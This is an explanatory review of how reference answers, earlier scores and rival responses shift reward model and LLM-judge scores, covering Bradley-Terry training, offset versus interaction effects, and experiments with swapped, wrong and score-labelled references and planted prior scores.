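# Anchoring effects of reference responses on reward model scores

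## What does it mean for a reference to anchor a reward score?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The simplest reward models read a question and one answer. Many newer ones also read a second text, which may be an answer presented as correct, an earlier draft with its score, or a rival answer to the same question. Anchoring occurs when this second text shifts the answer's score without carrying any information that justifies the shift. The term comes from psychology, where experimenters found that seeing an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates towards it.

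Most direct experiments on the effect used LLM judges, not reward models. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted, without special training, to grade or compare answers. The two are similar, since developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, but a result for one is only weak evidence about the other.

### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts from triples: a prompt, a response that an annotator preferred, and a response that the annotator rejected. The usual objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For one triple it is

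$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y_a the preferred response, y_b the rejected one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, σ gives 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

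The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 7.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

A model trained this way is typically a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the input as one sequence containing the prompt and then the response, each followed by a special end token. The network turns the last token into a vector, and a linear layer multiplies that vector by learned weights to get the score. *BiasReducer* (2026) writes this score as r = w·h + b, where h is the vector, w is the weights and b is a constant.

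A scalar reward model learns from pairs of responses but scores each response alone. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) stress this asymmetry in *PaTaRM* when they sort reward models by their inputs. A generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, often reads both responses in one context window and picks the better one. Other generative models grade a single response.

| Kind of reward model | What it reads when scoring | What it produces |
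|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Prompt and one response | One number |
| Generative, pairwise | Prompt and two responses | Text that names the better one |
| Generative, pointwise | Prompt and one response | A critique and a score |
| Generative, several responses together | Prompt and all the responses | A critique and a separate score for each |

Pointwise scoring grades one response by itself, while pairwise scoring chooses between two shown together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pointwise model as a function of a prompt and one response, and a pairwise model as a function of a prompt and two responses. Another survey, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), calls pointwise scoring the most widely used pattern.

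The label can mislead, though. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, call their DeepSeek-GRM models pointwise because each response gets its own score. But when there are several responses, the model reads them all together and writes one critique, from which a program extracts the scores. Each response can therefore act as a reference for the others, even though it gets its own score. For anchoring, the third column of the table matters much less than the second.

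### Where a second text gets in

A reference response is any response, other than the one being scored, that the reward model reads or that serves as a point of comparison. It can enter the model's input in four ways.

- A reference answer. The prompt includes an answer presented as correct or exemplary, and the model grades the response against it.
- A draft with its old score. A system that revises its answers may carry the previous verdict along. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, imitated this for LLM judges with a short block of metadata that held the attempt number and a prior score.
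- A competing response. Every pairwise model reads one. (The order in which the two appear can also sway the verdict; that is position bias, a separate fault.)
- An earlier turn of the conversation. *SKG-Eval* (2026) contains two prompts for the same GPT-4o judge, both asking for a grade from 1 to 5. One shows only the current user prompt and the reply, the other the whole conversation so far.

Sometimes a reference is included only because the reward model needs two responses to compare. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a generative reward model to compare pairs of responses. To score a single response, they had a language model write a reference response, presented the two in both orders, and averaged the two probabilities that the response being scored wins.

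*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "anchor" in a different sense. Its "anchor responses" are fixed reference responses used for ranking, so the word means a point of comparison and doesn't imply bias.

### Why the input format decides

A scalar reward model whose input is exactly one prompt and one response cannot be anchored at scoring time. Once training has fixed its weights, the score depends only on those two texts, so it cannot be changed by a rival answer or by a score someone gave an earlier draft. The model may still have other biases from the pairs in its training data. A developer may also subtract a reference's score from the model's output, but this happens after the model has scored the response.

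This protection comes from the input, not from the scalar architecture. In RRC, as in GRAM, the "input" x can be any token sequence, from a single question to a ten-turn conversation with earlier answers, complaints about them and scores. If the same scalar model is given the longer x, it computes the new score from the earlier answers too. With the linear layer of *BiasReducer*, the resulting shift in score is w·(h′ − h), where h is the vector for the response after the bare question and h′ is the vector for the same response after the full conversation. The layer's constant cancels, so the score changes if h′ − h has a nonzero component along w.

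That makes anchoring possible in a scalar model, which is a much weaker claim than that it happens, or that it is large.

### Anchoring, assimilation and contrast

In the standard demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, who said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. A 55-point difference between arbitrary numbers therefore produced a 20-point difference between estimates, a bit over a third as large. The explanation proposed at the time was that people start at the number they see and adjust too little. Kapetanovic and colleagues, who model their work on this experiment, note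 that the effect persists despite awareness, expertise and incentives to be accurate.

In psychology, "anchoring" often means only a pull towards a number seen earlier. *Anchoring effect* defines it as the "assimilation of a numeric judgement to a previously considered standard". This definition is too narrow for reward scores, because a reference can also push a score away.

Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, produced both assimilation and contrast in 1958 with one apparatus. Six students lifted weights of 55 to 141 grams and sorted them into categories from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). Then the weights came in pairs, and the experimenters told the students to call the first weight of each pair 6. When that first weight was 141 grams, the same as the heaviest in the series, judgements moved up towards it, which is assimilation.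 As it grew heavier, up to 347 grams, judgements moved down and crowded into a narrower range, which is contrast. Two supplementary experiments with light anchors, one on four people and one on three, gave the same pattern, though it was less pronounced in one of them.

A strong reference response could raise or lower the reward score of a fairly good answer judged beside it. The weight-lifting data don't settle which will happen with text, because text has no agreed measure of "near" and "remote", and six students lifting concealed weights are very different from a transformer. The experiment is useful mainly as a reason to test for shifts in both directions.

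The direction of an anchoring effect is also easy to confuse. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation shift an LLM judge's next one. The paper defines its bias score as positive when the judge moves towards the earlier verdicts, but it reports a main effect of −0.17 and describes it as a pull towards them. The definition and the result are inconsistent as written, so the direction has to be taken from the paper's description. Temkit also uses the term "anchoring" only for cases with an explicit number, and so does not apply it to this effect. A broader usage is more practical for reward models because a reference response usually has no number attached.

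### Offset and interaction

For any one prompt, the score of a response y in the presence of a reference r splits into three parts:

$$s(y \mid r) = q(y) + b(r) + c(y, r)$$

Here q(y) is the score the same model gives y without a reference. The offset b(r) is the part of the shift that is the same for all responses to the prompt, and the interaction c(y, r) is the rest, which differs between responses. To make this split unique, we define b(r) as the average shift over the responses being considered, so the values of c(y, r) sum to zero.

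Suppose a reward model scores three responses 8, 6 and 4 out of 10 without a reference. The other columns show invented scores for the same responses with each of three references.

| Response | No reference, q | Offset only | Pull towards a score of 2 | Shift that reorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Offset b | | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Interaction c (A, B, C) | | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, +1 | −1.5, +1.5, 0 |

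With a pure offset, every response loses a point. A still beats B by 2 points, and the best of the three responses is the same as before. But a system that accepts only answers scoring 8 or above would now reject A, so the harm depends on how the score is used.

The middle case applies the wheel of fortune effect to scores. Each result is halfway between the score without a reference and an anchor of 2. High scores fall further than low ones, so even this simple pull creates an interaction between the reference and the original score. The pull halves the gaps between scores but keeps their order. The last column shows the damaging case, in which B overtakes A although neither response has changed. This could happen if, for example, B shares its phrasing with the reference.

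An offset is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if all the responses are scored with the same reference. Suppose response A comes with a draft history that lowers its score from 8 to 5, while response B has no history and scores 6. B now ranks above A, even if the same history would lower every response's score by 3 points.

The distinction between an offset and an interaction also matters for training. When a scalar reward model learns from conversations, both responses in a preference pair normally follow the same history, so anything that history adds equally to both scores cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The loss therefore doesn't directly push the model to remove an offset, but it does penalise an interaction that reverses a labelled preference.

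A pairwise model gives no score without a second response, so the formula needs more care. If the model's verdicts followed Bradley-Terry exactly, the log-odds that y beats r would be q(y) − q(r), where q is now each response's latent strength. A stronger r would lower the log-odds for every y by the same amount. This offset is legitimate, because the task was to measure y against r. An interaction, where the effect of r varies with y, is more suspect. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues show that one version of their generative loss reduces to a Bradley-Terry term plus a regularising term, which makes the two kinds of model look nearly equivalent. But both quantities in the Bradley-Terry term come from a single string containing both responses, so the mathematics doesn't guarantee that response A's strength is independent of response B.

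### When a shift is an error

Suppose the prompt is "How many days lie between 3 March and 17 April?" The correct answer is 45, but a response gives 44 with tidy working, and a reward model that has not calculated the answer scores it 8 out of 10. With the correct answer added to the prompt, the model lowers the score to 2. This is a large shift and a large interaction, since correct responses would keep their scores or gain. It is also the correction the reference was meant to produce. The sizes of b and c therefore cannot distinguish bias from the proper use of evidence, and an experiment that reports only that scores moved has not shown anchoring.

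A shift in scores is an error if it moves them away from independent ground truth, such as a verified solution or human labels that were not in the model's input. It is also an error if it results from material unrelated to the quality of the response.

Kapetanovic and colleagues applied both criteria to LLM judges. In their main experiment, they kept 20 answer texts fixed and drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99 on a scale of 0 to 5. A random number gives no information about a fixed text, so independent judgements should have the same average with or without it. In a second experiment, on industry classification data with human labels, they planted wrong labels as earlier verdicts, and 10.18% of previously correct judgements changed to the planted label.

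One reasonable objection to the random scores is that the judges were told they were genuine earlier evaluations, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin. The paper acknowledges this difference. An evaluator who trusts a colleague's low mark and leans towards it is acting reasonably. The design still establishes that the verdicts depended on a number that should not have influenced them. It is harder to say whether the judge used the information in its prompt poorly, but this hardly matters for training, because the score is wrong either way.

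The two criteria can disagree. If a judge is too lenient, a random low anchor may bring its scores closer to those of human graders. By the second criterion this is still anchoring, and the improvement would disappear with a high anchor. Informative references can fail in the opposite way: a correct reference answer may lower the score of a response that is equally correct but presented differently. Only a comparison with ground truth can reveal this error. Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite work on human raters in which a prior score helped calibration when individual ratings were noisy, so seeing an earlier score is not a fault in itself.

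A reference can give information about the scale as well as the response. The students who lifted weights were told to call the heavy anchor, 347 grams, a 6. A 141-gram weight should then get a lower rating, so part of the contrast probably came from following the instruction. Likewise, an exemplary answer marked "10 out of 10" shows a grader what a 10 looks like, so lower marks for other answers may be correct recalibration. Earlier turns can also be informative. The *SKG-Eval* prompt that shows the whole conversation calls for a reply "consistent with the conversation", so a reply that contradicts turn two should lose points that it would keep under the other prompt.

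Some evidence remains ambiguous even with these distinctions. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) used GPT-4 as a judge to rate texts on several qualities within one prompt. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. The paper attributes this to anchoring on the score already written. Some correlation is legitimate, since human ratings also correlate, but 0.979 is far higher. However, the correlation alone doesn't establish anchoring, because a judge that cannot tell the two qualities apart would produce a high correlation even if it rated them in separate prompts.

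A correct hint can make a reward model's critique worse without making its verdict wrong. While building training data for their reward model, Liu and colleagues sometimes told it in the prompt which response was best. They kept only outputs whose scores agreed with the known answer, but found that the critiques still sometimes took a shortcut, especially on reasoning tasks. The hint is informative and shifts the score towards the truth, so the shift is not an error by either criterion. A check on final scores would also miss the problem with the critique.

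## Does a reference answer in the prompt pull scores towards it?

Some LLM judges give scores close to the score of a reference answer in their prompt, although the best evidence for this has a confound. In other experiments, judges instead ignored references they were told to follow. Almost all of this evidence concerns LLM judges, not trained reward models. Whether either behaviour is a mistake depends on how reliable the reference is and how many different answers are acceptable.

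### References labelled with a score

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) started from a problem at Ant Group, where the researchers were using an LLM judge to grade a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt, the scores of unrelated responses shifted.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contains a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, an instruction, the response to grade and, optionally, a reference answer labelled with its own score. The judge writes feedback and then a whole number from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues held the instruction and the response fixed and compared the scores with and without the reference. They tested five judges on two benchmarks, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001 responses). Both come with human scores and a full-mark reference answer for each instruction.

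If s is a response's score without the reference and s′ its score with it, their two measures of change over n responses are

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[s'_i \neq s_i\big] \qquad \text{mean absolute deviation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|s'_i - s_i\big|$$

The flip rate is the share of responses whose score changed. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the score change, in points, counting unchanged scores as zero. The table shows both for a full-mark reference on BiGGen Bench. The last column gives the flip rate for a prompt with no reference and the rubric listed from 5 down to 1, a change that adds no information.

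| Judge | Flip rate, full-mark reference | Mean absolute deviation | Flip rate, reversed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.56 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 0.49 | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 0.77 | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 0.44 | 46.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.4% | 0.41 | 31.0% |

Reversing the rubric alone changed about a quarter of GPT-4o's scores (last column), which makes its flip rate of 45.5% less dramatic. For Mistral-Small the reference changed only slightly more scores than the reversal did, and for Qwen3-8B it changed fewer. When a score changed, the average size of the change (the deviation divided by the flip rate) was between 1.1 and 1.3 points for four judges, but 2.0 for Qwen3-32B. The same judge's figure on FLASK is 1.5, and 2.0 is so far out of line that a misprint in the paper seems possible.

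Neither measure shows which way scores moved, so Li and colleagues also counted how often each judge gave each score. When the reference had a label from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give scores close to that label. The judges scored the same responses in every condition, so this pattern is a sign of assimilation.

With full-mark references, by contrast, agreement with human scores was at or near the highest on both benchmarks, and higher than with no reference or with lower-labelled references. The paper plots this comparison without printing the numbers, but some of its other results suggest a rough size for the gain. They use Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 without a reference to 0.605 with a full-mark reference and a majority vote over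 three runs. On FLASK, it rose from 0.553 to 0.634. Some of the gain may come from the vote.

So the reference changed nearly half of GPT-4o's scores and appears to have made them more accurate. Neither the flip rate nor the mean absolute deviation can show whether scores became more accurate, as an invented example illustrates.

| Response | Human score | Judge, no reference | With a helpful reference | With a harmful reference |
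|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Both references produce a flip rate of 75% and a mean absolute deviation of 1.0. The helpful reference makes every score agree with the human graders' scores, but the harmful one makes the worst response tie with the best.

The no-reference score is also a poor estimate of the true score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judges, three of them trained specifically for judging, and found that ratings without a reference cluster near the top of the scale. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all responses a 5 when it had no reference. Some of the flips therefore probably correct scores that were too lenient.

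### The label or the text?

The full-mark references came with the benchmarks. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to produce the references for scores 1 to 4. One model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of a given score, and the other checked it and sent it back if it didn't fit. A reference labelled 2 is therefore also a bad answer. When scores gather around 2, the cause could be the score label, the reference's poor quality, or both.

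The scores moved towards the label, which suggests that the number itself caused at least part of the shift. If the judges had mainly compared the response with the weak text, a contrast effect should have made an average response look good and raised its score. This is only a hint, because a judge might also take the labelled example as a lesson in how strictly to read the rubric.

A cleaner experiment would attach different labels to the same text and different texts to the same label. If scores followed the label while the text stayed fixed, the number would be the cause. (A prior score with no reference text, like the random ones that Kapetanovic and colleagues planted, avoids the confound altogether.)

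There is also a reason, independent of the label, why a full-mark reference might help more than a mediocre one. On a question with one right answer, a response that agrees with a perfect answer is probably good, and one that contradicts it is probably bad. A response that differs from a 2-point answer could deserve a 1 or a 5, so a judge that relies on that answer has little to gain and can easily be wrong.

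### When judges don't follow the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a wrong reference. They took questions from four datasets with short factual answers and replaced the reference answers. In a random swap, the new reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name for another. In a plausible swap, it is a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For example, for the item "Iceland is made up of a series of" in SciQ, a dataset of science questions, the original answer is "volcanoes" and the plausible swap is "glaciers".

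Each question also has two candidate answers of sentence length, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the swapped reference. The judge sees one reference and one candidate at a time. Its task is to grade against the reference it has, so "correct" is the right verdict whenever the two match, even if both are false. A judge's accuracy with a given set of references is therefore the average of two shares:

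$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of matching candidates accepted} + \text{share of non-matching candidates rejected}\big)$$

The paper's "reference-polarity accuracy gap" is this accuracy with the original references minus the accuracy with the swapped ones.

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen LLM judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random swaps and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible swaps. GPT-5, the newest of the thirteen, fell from 97.6% to 95.3% with random swaps on SciQ, and its losses on the other datasets were similar or smaller. The paper therefore overstates its results when it describes substantial drops for all judges.

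GPT-4o marked nearly everything incorrect when the prompt contained a swapped reference, so its 49.8% accuracy doesn't reflect random guessing. The table below compares five of the judges on SciQ random swaps with four simple rules a judge could follow.

| Rule or judge | True answers rejected, as instructed | Answers matching the swapped reference accepted, as instructed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
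| Rule: use only the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rule: use only stored knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule: accept if both agree | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Rule: accept if either agrees | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |

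Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the reference and rely on parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training. This describes Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B fairly well, since they accepted 58% and 77% of the true answers even though the reference contradicted them. It describes GPT-4o less well, because GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers, which a judge using only its parametric knowledge would have accepted. GPT-4o's verdicts are closest to accepting an answer only if it matches the reference and is also true. The small Qwen reasoning model is about as accurate but behaves in nearly the opposite way, accepting an answer if either condition holds.

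### Is stored knowledge the cause?

To isolate the cause, Lee and colleagues replaced the dataset's reference with the judge's own answer. They asked each judge the question with no reference in the prompt, kept the cases where its answer differed from the dataset's, and used that answer as the new reference. In one case, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

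For these items, the accuracy gap on NQ-Open, a dataset of real search queries, shrank to almost zero. The judges could evidently do the task with a replaced reference, so neither the replacement alone nor a general inability to follow the instructions explains the earlier drops.

However, this test supports the stored-knowledge explanation less firmly than it seems to. In these cases the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so if every contradiction lowered accuracy, the judges should have done worse with the original reference than with the swapped one. They did about equally well with both, probably because of how the questions were selected. The judge tends to get these questions wrong, or the two answers are nearly synonyms, so its stored knowledge is weak or the conflict is slight.

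Other comparisons in the paper fit the idea that the strength of the judge's knowledge matters. Every judge in one comparison lost more accuracy when the swapped-in reference was a very famous person than when it was an obscure one. On FreshQA, which labels how quickly each fact changes, the gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. The gap did not shrink consistently with model size, and it was larger for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 than for the 7-billion-parameter version.

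Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict shrank its gap on SciQ from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible swaps but widened it from 48.7 to 66.2 with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had used world knowledge in its written reasoning to dispute the reference. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference and the candidate answer were both Bing Russell, but the model rejected them because the answer should be Shere Khan. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced the random-swap gap to 34.1 points, which is still large.

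### Following a mistake

The verdict on Bing Russell doesn't look like a failure of knowledge. Lee and colleagues count it as an error because the judge's job was to grade against the reference. That is a sensible requirement, since facts change after a model's training ends and some datasets use counterfactual answers on purpose. But if the wrong reference is a mistake in the answer key, the correct verdicts are reversed, and accuracy against the facts is 100% minus accuracy against the reference. GPT-5's accuracy would then be 4.7% instead of 95.3%, and the judge that looks most robust in the swapped-reference test would make the most errors.

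Reference answers sometimes contain mistakes. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 GPT-4-written references for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. They found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

They corrected these references and added 160 new finance questions, with answers written by finance professionals. Six language models answered the questions, giving 1,200 responses, and experts marked each one as correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then judged the responses, with different references in the prompt. A "wrong" reference was the expert's answer, edited by a human to change the result but keep the style. A "random" reference was the answer to a different question.

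The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's κ, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. The last two columns split the results by whether the judge itself had answered the question correctly.

| Reference in the prompt | All | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
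| GPT-4o's answer, verified as correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.10. κ depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, so the figure for all questions need not lie between the other two. A correct reference helped most on questions the judge could not answer, raising κ from 0.22 to 0.57. The verified GPT-4o answers helped nearly as much as the experts' answers, so the benefit comes mainly from the reference being correct and much less from a human having written it.

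Wrong references cut agreement by more than half compared with no reference. Agreement fell because judges rejected correct responses; they still accepted few incorrect ones. This effect is an interaction rather than an offset, because correct responses lose points while most incorrect ones already score zero.

With a wrong reference, judges did no better on questions they could answer (κ = 0.22) than on those they couldn't (κ = 0.24). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges simply prefer what they know, but it fits GPT-4o's behaviour in the swapped-reference experiment. If a judge accepts only answers that match both the reference and its stored knowledge, that knowledge can lead it to reject a false answer that matches the reference, but not to accept a true one that doesn't. Krumdick and colleagues found some cases where a judge identified the reference as wrong and correctly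 accepted a response that contradicted it. But when judges accepted a response despite a wrong reference, the usual reason was a reasoning error, such as claiming that the two agreed.

How believable the reference is also seems to matter. A reference for another question left overall agreement about the same as having no reference, but a slightly altered reference seriously reduced it. Lee and colleagues found something similar with a different design. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched a random swap and 60.5% of those that matched a plausible one. This is a problem in practice because mistakes in real answer keys are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps.

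Krumdick and colleagues also ran five leading reward models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The reward models were not given a reference, so the results provide no evidence about anchoring. They do show the disadvantage of judging without one, since even the weakest LLM judge with an expert reference outperformed the best reward model.

### Good answers that don't match

A correct reference can still mislead if it omits other correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) looked at short factual questions whose datasets list the acceptable answers. In a pilot with 141 answers, exact matching against the lists rejected all 26 wrong answers but also 48 of the 115 correct ones. These correct answers were rejected because of paraphrasing, partly wrong references and incomplete lists.

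An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase of a reference answer, but it can still give a low score to a correct answer that the list of references leaves out. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked as incorrect but their own annotators judged factually correct. LLM judges that had only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges that had facts retrieved from outside gave them 0.645 to 0.780. Because the references had already failed in all 26 cases, the scores measure how harshly judges treat such answers, not how common they are.

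In a later sample of 998 answers, Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of those the dataset marked incorrect were factually correct. Only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. The judges also erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. Among 624 answers from the development work, yes-or-no judging against the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. The judge in the later sample was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on. It is much newer than GPT-4o, but its yes-or-no verdicts were still far too strict on correct answers and only slightly too lenient on wrong ones.

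Feng and colleagues conclude that a grader can trust a match between an answer and the reference, but should look for independent evidence when they don't match. Extra evidence doesn't always help, though, because on answers labelled correct in the dataset, the judge that had only the references made fewer errors than their own fact-checking grader.

Summaries are a harder case because a reference is only one of many good summaries of a news article. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked an LLM judge to find factual errors in 310 machine-written news summaries. They scored it on 632 sentences, about half of which human annotators had marked as containing errors. The judge wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it saw only the summary, and 31% when it also saw the article. When a correct, human-written reference summary was added next to the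 article, the figure rose to 70%.

The judge still had the article and could have checked every sentence against it, yet its rate of false alarms was much closer to the 85% it produced with the reference alone. This is probably because a reference summary leaves out things that other good summaries include. A judge that treats the reference as the standard will report a true sentence as unsupported if the reference doesn't mention it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compares the summary with the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article, but they didn't test this interpretation separately.

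Reference answers did help the judge on questions with a single answer. On HaluEval QA, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers accepted. The judge scored 0.852 when given the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead. Part of that difference arises because a correct answer to such a question largely repeats the reference. But adding the reference to the background knowledge also raised accuracy by about 0.05, whereas doing so on the news summaries had lowered accuracy by 0.15.

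The authors work for a company, Hosho, and the summary result comes from one judge and one dataset. It held up in two further runs, and the authors had recorded the prediction beforehand, though only in a private repository. The explanation is also plausible. The less often good answers resemble the reference, the weaker a mismatch is as evidence of poor quality, and the more a judge errs by treating every mismatch as a fault.

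### How much weight a reference deserves

For a question with one correct answer, a short calculation shows when a judge should prefer the reference to its own answer. Let p be the probability that the reference is correct and k the probability that the judge's own answer is. Suppose that the two disagree and that their errors are independent. Then the odds that the reference is the correct one are

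$$\frac{P(\text{reference right, judge wrong})}{P(\text{judge right, reference wrong})} = \frac{p\,(1-k)}{k\,(1-p)}$$

This is above 1 exactly when p is greater than k. The judge should follow whichever source is more often right, so a fixed instruction to always or never follow the reference will be wrong for some answer keys.

The data from Krumdick and colleagues include both situations. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. The experts' references for those questions are presumably close to 100% correct, so GPT-4o should follow them almost every time. On the MT-Bench questions, GPT-4o was right 75.0% of the time, while only 25 of the 40 original references (62.5%) were sound. By the formula, when the two disagreed, GPT-4o's own answer would be correct about 1.8 times as often as the reference. This estimate is rough because some of the 15 faulty references did have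 the right final answer. If more than five of them did, the reference would be correct more often than GPT-4o's answer.

By this measure, GPT-4o followed references too little in the swapped-reference experiment only if the swapped answers are treated as authoritative, for example as updates to facts that had changed since its training. The judges in *No Free Labels* clearly followed incorrect references too much on questions they could answer themselves. The formula doesn't apply to questions with many good answers, because the reference and the judge's preferred answer can both be right. The judge on the news summaries went wrong by treating a difference from the reference as a contradiction.

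The assumption of independent errors matters most when the judge writes its own reference. Such a reference is wrong on the same questions as the judge, so it adds no outside information and can lead the judge to treat a mistake as the standard. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, using its own answer as a reference raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions it could not answer, κ was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer, and 0.83 with an expert's. The fall from 0.30 to 0.16 is about as large as the margins of error.

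## Does an earlier answer or an earlier score pull the next judgement?

LLM judges tend to give an unchanged text a lower score when the prompt reports a low score from an earlier round. The main experiment changed several parts of the prompt at once, so it is less clear how much of the drop comes from the number itself. For trained reward models, the evidence is indirect. One reward model ranked responses almost as well without the early turns of a conversation, but with other reward models, a few irrelevant words in a response often changed which response scored higher.

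### An old score beside an unchanged text

Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the 20 answers for their main experiment, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional work, which would typically score between 3 and 5 out of 5. Eight LLM judges then graded every answer under three conditions:

- No metadata: the prompt contains the task, the answer and the rubric.
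- Revision: the prompt also says that the answer is a revision.
- Prior score: the prompt adds an attempt number from 1 to 4 and the random prior score.

The prior score was always below 4, the mark for acceptance, because in a real revision loop an accepted answer would not come back.

Each judge graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The 192,000 calls produced 185,271 valid scores. Repeated calls on one text only show how a judge treats that text, so Kapetanovic and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the 20 tasks. The table compares the prior-score condition with the no-metadata condition.

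| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
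| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest average drop, but its wide interval means the drop varied a lot from task to task. Acceptance rates for the two larger Llama models barely changed, and the changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rate for the smallest Llama model did change, and the rates for the two best-known commercial models changed most, so neither size nor general ability seems to protect a judge.

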